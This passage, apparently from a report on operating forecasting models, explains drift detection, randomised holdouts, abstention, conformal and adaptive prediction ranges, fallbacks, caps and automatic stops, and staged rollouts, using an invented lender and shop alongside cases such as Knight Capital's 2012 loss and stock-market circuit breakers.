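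*What Changed?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between two well-known detectors tested on artificial data. DDM, which detects a rising error rate, missed 5% of changes but had a false-alarm rate of 65%. ADWIN, which compares recent errors with older ones, had a false-alarm rate of 18% but missed 60% of changes in one type of data. For the changes they detected, DDM took between 21 and 660 steps and ADWIN took between 56 and 5,320. Both detectors use the model's errors, so a lender would have to add the year's wait for labels to these delays.

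### What organisations monitor

Many organisations may do much less than this. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the United States, and found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI in health care. One medical informatics chief said that their centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and then started with a yearly check. Another interviewee recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense.

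The interviewees knew that models become less accurate over time. Owens and colleagues suggest that institutions neglect monitoring partly because they want to adopt new tools quickly, and partly because not knowing about harms may protect them from liability. The researchers interviewed 21 people, some found through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common good monitoring is. But the interviewees worked closely with medical AI, often at large academic centres, so smaller hospitals probably don't do better.

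### Labels that the system has changed

Even known outcomes can be a misleading measure of a forecast's accuracy, because the decisions it triggers affect them. A sepsis alert may prompt the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An organisation can avoid this distortion by measuring accuracy on a *randomised holdout*, a small share of cases chosen at random to which it doesn't apply the model's decision.

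Suppose the invented lender approves a random 1% of the 4,000 applicants it would otherwise refuse each month, and 12% of those approved default. These 40 loans lose an average of $420 each, so the holdout costs $16,800 a month, or about $200,000 a year. In return, the lender learns whether 480 applicants a year repay, which it could not learn if it refused them. Each had a 1-in-100 chance of approval, so the lender can count each loan as 100 applicants when it estimates how well its model works for everyone who applies.

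The 12% default rate has a margin of error of about three points, which is small enough to confirm that the refused applicants, as a group, default more often than the 5% break-even rate. But if only one in a hundred of them is a baker, the lender will see about five bakers' loans a year, too few to learn whether refusing bakers is a mistake. The lender could make these loans only to applicants just above the threshold, who might default at 6% and cost $60 each, but it would learn nothing about the rest.

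The ethical objection to the lottery is that the lender knowingly lends to people who are likely to default. In this example, about 58 borrowers a year would default, and some would be left with debts and a damaged credit record. In other systems, the lottery withholds help, as when a hospital silences alerts for randomly chosen patients. The usual reply is that without a lottery, a lender may refuse good borrowers for years without finding out. This reply is more convincing when nobody knows whether the usual action is right, the possible harm is small, and people can consent. It would justify a lottery for small loans much more easily than one for releasing defendants whom a court considers dangerous. To study decisions about such defendants, researchers can sometimes use the nearly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges instead, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did.

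### When retraining helps

Retraining works best when the world has changed, the input data are sound, and the new labels reflect the change. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that updating their model after drift alarms improved its performance during the pandemic. The model forecast deaths within two weeks, so new labels arrived quickly.

A lender that retrains its model six months into a recession has no twelve-month outcomes yet for loans made during the recession. When the first month's outcomes arrive, they cover only 6,000 of the 200,000 loans in the training data, so the overall default rate in those data rises only from 2% to 2.03%. Discarding older loans would speed up the adjustment, but Baier and Dragiev warn that a model trained on a short period can forget patterns that don't appear in that period. A model trained only on a recession might overestimate risk when the economy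 recovers.

If the fault is in the data pipeline, the organisation should usually repair the pipeline rather than retrain the model. Suppose a credit bureau's file starts recording unknown debts as zeros. A model retrained on that file will learn to treat the false zeros as normal, and may then go wrong when someone fixes the file. Alarms often don't distinguish such faults from changes that require retraining. In *What Changed?*, detectors that tracked the model's errors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, which wrongly implied that the model needed retraining.

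Retraining can entrench an error when the model's own decisions determine the new labels, as with the wrongly refused bakers. UnitedHealth staff reportedly had to keep nursing-home stays close to the length a model projected. A model retrained on such stays would learn that patients need no more care than it had projected. A lender with a randomised holdout can check for such errors by testing the old and retrained models on holdout loans that it kept out of training, because some of these loans went to people the old model would have refused.

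## Limits on automatic action: abstention, fallbacks and stops

Even with early repayment data, the invented lender would need more than four months to notice that a recession had raised its default rate, and its pipeline would keep approving loans in the meantime. Other safeguards limit the damage before anyone notices a fault, by passing doubtful cases to someone else, restricting how much a pipeline can do, or delaying irreversible steps.

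### Abstention

A model *abstains* when it withholds a forecast and the case goes to a person or a simpler rule instead. Abstention is meant for cases where the model's stated confidence is low. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, traces the best rule for abstaining to Chow. In the rule's simplest form, a mistake carries a penalty of 1, handing over a case carries a penalty of *d*, and the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above *d*.

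The lender loses $5,700 on a default but forgoes only $300 by refusing a good borrower. Suppose an officer's review costs $20 and removes a tenth of the expected cost of the cheaper decision, whether that is to lend or to refuse. Review is then worthwhile only if that expected cost is above $200, which is the case when the estimated probability of default is between about 3.5% and 33%.

A model that abstains more should make fewer mistakes on the cases it keeps, but it leaves more work for others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measured this trade-off for three models that forecast whether students would answer questions correctly. The study ran each model repeatedly with random parts switched off and withheld the fifth of forecasts that varied most. The withheld forecasts were wrong 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the rest. By my arithmetic, withholding them lowered the error rate on the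 remaining cases by only 8% to 11%, for example from 20% to about 18%.

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on who handles the withheld cases. *READY or Not* points out that an abstention rate does not show what happens to those cases, and reviewers can add errors as well as remove them.

Abstention also fails when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose the lender sends estimates between 3% and 8% to an officer. If a credit bureau's file records unknown debts as zero, an applicant with heavy debts may get an estimate of 0.5%, and the rule will approve the loan without review. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns that confidence itself can become unreliable when the data shift, so that a model abstains too often or answers cases unlike any in its training data. A separate check for unfamiliar inputs would catch some of those cases, but not the false zeros, because many applicants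 really have no debts.

### Ranges built from past errors

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put a range around its next forecast. Suppose a shop's model forecasts milk sales on ten days that played no part in its training, and misses by 4, 11, 2, 7, 23, 1, 9, 3, 14 and 6 crates. The shop then takes these steps:

1. It sorts the errors by size: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14, 23.
2. It treats tomorrow's error as an eleventh. If the days are exchangeable, tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking.
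3. The chance that tomorrow's error is no larger than the ninth in the list, 14 crates, is therefore 9 in 11, or 82%. The chance that it is no larger than the tenth, 23 crates, is 91%.
4. If the forecast for tomorrow is 120 crates, the shop gets a range of 106 to 134 for at least 80% coverage, or 97 to 143 for at least 90%.

With *n* past errors, the shop multiplies *n* + 1 by the coverage it wants, rounds up, and uses the error in that position, counting from the smallest. For 95% coverage, that is position 11, but the shop has only ten errors, so the range has to be infinite. It needs at least 19 errors for a finite range.

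The shop could then place orders automatically only when the range is narrow enough. The 90% coverage doesn't depend on a good model, because a bad one gets wide ranges. But the 90% is an average over all days. If one day in ten has a promotion, coverage could be 95% on ordinary days and 45% on promotion days.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the method gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a range, and a set containing both is a reason to abstain. Average coverage can be even more misleading here. If 98% of borrowers repay, a lender that always gives the set "repays" has 98% coverage but misses every default.

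### What happens outside familiar conditions

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways of producing ranges meant to contain the true outcome 95% of the time, using seven engineering datasets. When the test cases resembled the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. On harder cases, such as a power plant on days hotter than any in training or an engine with a new type of fault, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave a range.

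In one dataset of simulated buildings, models trained on glazing ratios of up to 25% predicted the heating needs of buildings at 40%. Models based on decision trees repeat their outermost value beyond the training data, so two of them predicted an average of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the figure for 25% glazing, when the actual average was 25.4. Conformal ranges are based on past errors, and those around tree-based forecasts contained only 3% to 4% of the outcomes because the errors came from buildings for which the models worked well.

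The twelfth method gives more weight to past errors from cases like the new one, and abstains if it has too few similar cases. On average, it abstained on 85% of the hard cases. At the invented lender, that would send 8,500 applications a month to officers when conditions changed, enough work for about nine people. The method's remaining answers were usually reliable, but when predicting concrete strength, it answered only about eight cases per run, and its ranges contained only 67% of those outcomes.

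Similar changes can also affect models very differently. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain forecasting tasks into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage loss ranged from under 1% to over 70%. Common drift measures, including PSI, flagged all eight tasks, but their values had almost no relation to the size of the loss. Retraining recovered about 19 percentage points, but after adjusting for the number of tests, this could be due to chance.

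### Ranges that adapt

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the range after every outcome. Let α be the share of misses the user accepts, say 10%. The method keeps a working value αₜ, uses it to set the next range, and updates it by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ was 0.005 in their tests. A miss therefore lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows it. One miss cancels nine hits, so the method balances at one miss in ten.

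After *T* forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*)

This holds however the data change, because αₜ can't move far outside the interval from 0 to 1. When αₜ is below 0, the range is infinite and can't miss, which pushes αₜ back up. When αₜ is above 1, the range is empty and always misses, which pushes it back down. Since each hit raises αₜ and each miss lowers it, αₜ can stay within these limits only if misses occur at about the right rate.

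The guarantee is weak unless there are many forecasts. With α₁ at 10% and γ at 0.005, it keeps the miss rate over *T* forecasts within about 181/*T* of the target. Guaranteeing a gap of no more than two percentage points therefore takes about 9,050 forecasts, or about 25 years of daily forecasts.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the stream of data, not for any particular moment or group, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker for that reason. Starting from 10%, the method could miss 23 times in a row before the range had to become infinite. A shop whose ranges miss on 36 days a year has about 90% coverage even if all 36 are promotion days. An organisation could even meet the guarantee by giving an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

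In practice, the method does much better than the worst case. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over two-year windows. The coverage of the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90%, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed ranges failed. But coverage can be poor for a month and still average close to 90% over two years. In simulations in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), an abrupt change cut the coverage of standard conformal ranges from 90% to about 84%, while the coverage of adaptive ranges stayed near 90%.

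Later tests showed drawbacks to the adaptive method. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) found that on Amazon and Google share prices, the method tended to give wide ranges and its coverage varied more than that of rival methods. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six methods on 2,000 half-hourly readings of Australian electricity demand. DtACI, a later version of the adaptive method, covered 93.9% of outcomes but missed up to six in a row. At least one of its ranges was infinite, which made the average infinite too. A pipeline would have to treat an infinite range as an abstention.

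Forecast ranges with good average coverage may also be unreliable for the outcomes that matter most. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) reviews earlier work in which conformal ranges for electricity prices had coverage within half a percentage point of their 90% target, compared with 81% coverage for a rival method. But the conformal ranges were wider, and according to the paper, such results don't establish whether they improve forecasts of the outcomes that matter most. In the traffic study by Wang and colleagues, adaptively widening the ranges hardly helped when traffic was changing between free flow and congestion.

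Delayed outcomes weaken the method further. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) proves that the guarantee still holds in the long run, but the limit on the gap between the actual and target miss rates grows in proportion to the delay. If the invented lender forecast the defaults among each day's loans and waited 365 days to learn the outcomes, the same settings would guarantee a miss rate within two percentage points of the target only after about 9,000 years. A larger step size would shorten this time but make the ranges less stable.

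In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, coverage typically took 100 to 250 steps to recover from an abrupt change. Longer delays deepened the drop in coverage but didn't consistently prolong it. The researchers chose the best step size for each delay after seeing the simulated outcomes, which an organisation couldn't do. Adaptive ranges therefore suit a shop or a power company much better than a lender, which waits longer to learn outcomes.

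### Fallbacks

When a model abstains or its data stop arriving, the pipeline needs a *fallback*, a simpler method that takes over. For example, a shop's system can order what the shop sold on the same day last week, and an insulin pump returns to a preset rate.

Falling back to a simple rule makes forecasts less accurate on days when the model would have been fine. Suppose the shop's model has an average error of 6 crates normally and 30 when something is wrong, while the simple rule has an average error of 12 either way. The rule is better only if the chance of a fault is above 25%. If an alarm is right one time in ten, switching to the rule each time it sounds would make the shop's orders worse.

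A physical model can be a stronger fallback, because its equations may still hold in conditions that no past data cover. But the results for record heat are mixed, so an organisation has to test which method fails less and should check that the two don't share a weakness. For example, if the shop's till stops reporting sales, last week's figure may be as wrong as the model's forecast. Evidence for fallbacks comes mostly from comparing the accuracy of forecasting methods, which doesn't show how well organisations recognise when to switch.

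### Caps, delays and automatic stops

Caps limit the size or number of automatic actions, and so address faults that make a pipeline do far too much. The invented lender normally approves about 200 of its 333 daily applications. Suppose a broken file makes the model approve everyone, nobody notices for ten days, and each applicant it should have refused costs it $420 on average, as in the holdout example. The exposure formula gives these results:

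| Safeguard | Wrong approvals | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 333 × 0.4 × 10 = 1,333 | $560,000 |
| Cap of 240 approvals a day | 240 × 0.4 × 10 = 960 | $403,000 |
| Automatic stop at 240 approvals | 240 × 0.4 × 1 = 96 | $40,000 |

The cap alone prevents just over a quarter of the wrong approvals, because the pipeline keeps making them up to the limit each day. The stop prevents 93%, because it also ends the fault on the first day.

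A false alarm would cost the lender about $36,000 if a whole day's borrowers went elsewhere. The stop is still worthwhile if more than about 7% of alarms are for faults this serious. Normal variation would rarely trigger it, since the daily number of approvals has a standard deviation of about nine. But a stop needs a safe fallback. Switching off a sepsis alert, for example, leaves patients without a warning unless nurses resume their own checks.

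Neither safeguard would help much in a recession that raised defaults from 2% to 3%, because the lender would still approve 200 applications a day. To limit that loss, it would need a cap, for example on total outstanding automatic loans, that was low enough to restrict normal business.

Delaying an irreversible step leaves time for other checks. If the lender waited two days before sending money, it could cancel most loans approved because of the broken file, provided someone checked the inputs during the wait. If the delay led 2% of borrowers to go elsewhere, the lender would lose about $21,600 a month in profit. A two-day delay would not help with an error that takes a year to appear. These estimates are based on invented figures. Good evidence on such limits comes mainly from financial markets.

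### What financial markets show

The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers that send orders to an exchange to have automatic controls. These must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake.

The trading firm Knight Capital lacked such controls on 1 August 2012, when old code on one of its eight order-routing servers started sending orders repeatedly. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight built up positions worth billions of dollars, and it lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. Staff trying to fix the problem made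 it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working.

The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so an automatic stop after five minutes might have saved around $400 million. The fault was in software rather than a forecast, but a limit on orders works the same way for both. The case also shows that a firm may lack a working limit even when the law requires one. It is no guide to how many similar losses the rule has prevented, since rejected orders rarely make the news.

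US exchanges can halt trading across the whole stock market. They normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. However, its members help run the system, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without a halt. A shorter halt may also have helped during the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the price of a major futures contract began to recover just after trading in it stopped for five seconds.

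Halts can also cause the rush they are meant to prevent. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing use a theoretical model to show that a halt can make prices more volatile and increase the chance of reaching the trigger. Economists call this pull towards the trigger the "magnet effect". In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt at 5% and a full-day closure at 7%. The market triggered both on the first day and again three days later, and the regulator then suspended the system. After the first halt, traders were only two percentage points from the full-day closure, which gave them a reason to sell quickly.

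Halting parts of a connected system can also cause problems in other parts. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products. Traders then found it hard to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

The magnet effect matters less where people can't see the trigger, as most loan applicants can't. But if brokers learned that the lender stopped at 240 approvals, they might all send their applications in the morning. The Chinese case also suggests deciding in advance what someone must check before a pipeline restarts, and not restarting it just below the next limit.

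### Checks before release

Before letting a model act, an organisation can find some faults by running it on live data and only recording its outputs, as nine US hospitals did with the second sepsis model. This *trial run* reveals broken inputs, unsuitable thresholds and too many alerts. It takes time, and a lender needs more than a year to check accuracy fully. It can't reveal how people will respond to the model's decisions, or how those decisions will change outcomes.

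A *staged rollout* lets the model act on a small share of cases first. If a new model raised the error rate on the applications it handled by two percentage points, the lender would make 24 extra wrong decisions in twelve months by using it for 1% of applications, compared with 2,400 by using it for all of them. However, the lender would make only about 60 loans a month with the new model. It needs 3,800 loans to detect a rise in defaults from 2% to 3%, which would take more than five years to collect, plus the time to see whether the borrowers default.

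A small first stage is therefore most useful against large faults that people take a fixed time to notice, such as when they read a report every Monday. It does little to limit the harm if an automatic check needs a fixed number of cases to detect the fault. At a lender that approves 60% of applications, ten approvals in a row would be suspicious, but a faulty model would make the same ten decisions whether it took three days at 1% of applications or under an hour at full scale. The new model also has to make real decisions during the stages. Knight copied its new code to its servers in stages over several days, but didn't switch it on until the morning of the disaster.

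Trial runs and staged rollouts test only the conditions that happen to occur. In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) propose constructing rarer conditions to test forecasts against. They criticise existing tests for adding random noise or gaps to old data, when real failures have a structure. For example, during the winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021, record heating demand coincided with frozen power plants and sensor failures.

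Zhao and colleagues propose that a tester apply a described event to a real series and record its settings and difficulty. For example, a heatwave might raise electricity demand by 10%, 20% or 30% for three days while a fifth of the sensors fail. The tester would report the error at each level to show the level at which a model starts to fail. Zhao and colleagues want tests to include brief events and lasting changes, affecting one series or several, and faults that spread from one part of a system to another.

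They suggest that testers keep some combinations of settings secret to prevent developers from training models to pass. To the objection that invented events are less realistic than historical ones, they reply that a scenario can preserve the structure of a real failure, and that history contains too few failures of each kind. This reply is reasonable for a broken sensor, because the true outcome stays the same and the tester can measure the error exactly. But for a recession, somebody has to decide how many borrowers would default, so the result depends on the most doubtful assumption.

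The paper argues for such tests but contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence that they predict failures in use. A lender could still learn a lot by taking last month's applications, changing every debt to zero, and running them through a copy of the whole pipeline to see whether approvals stop at 240. A similar test would probably have revealed that Knight's $2 million limit wasn't connected to anything.
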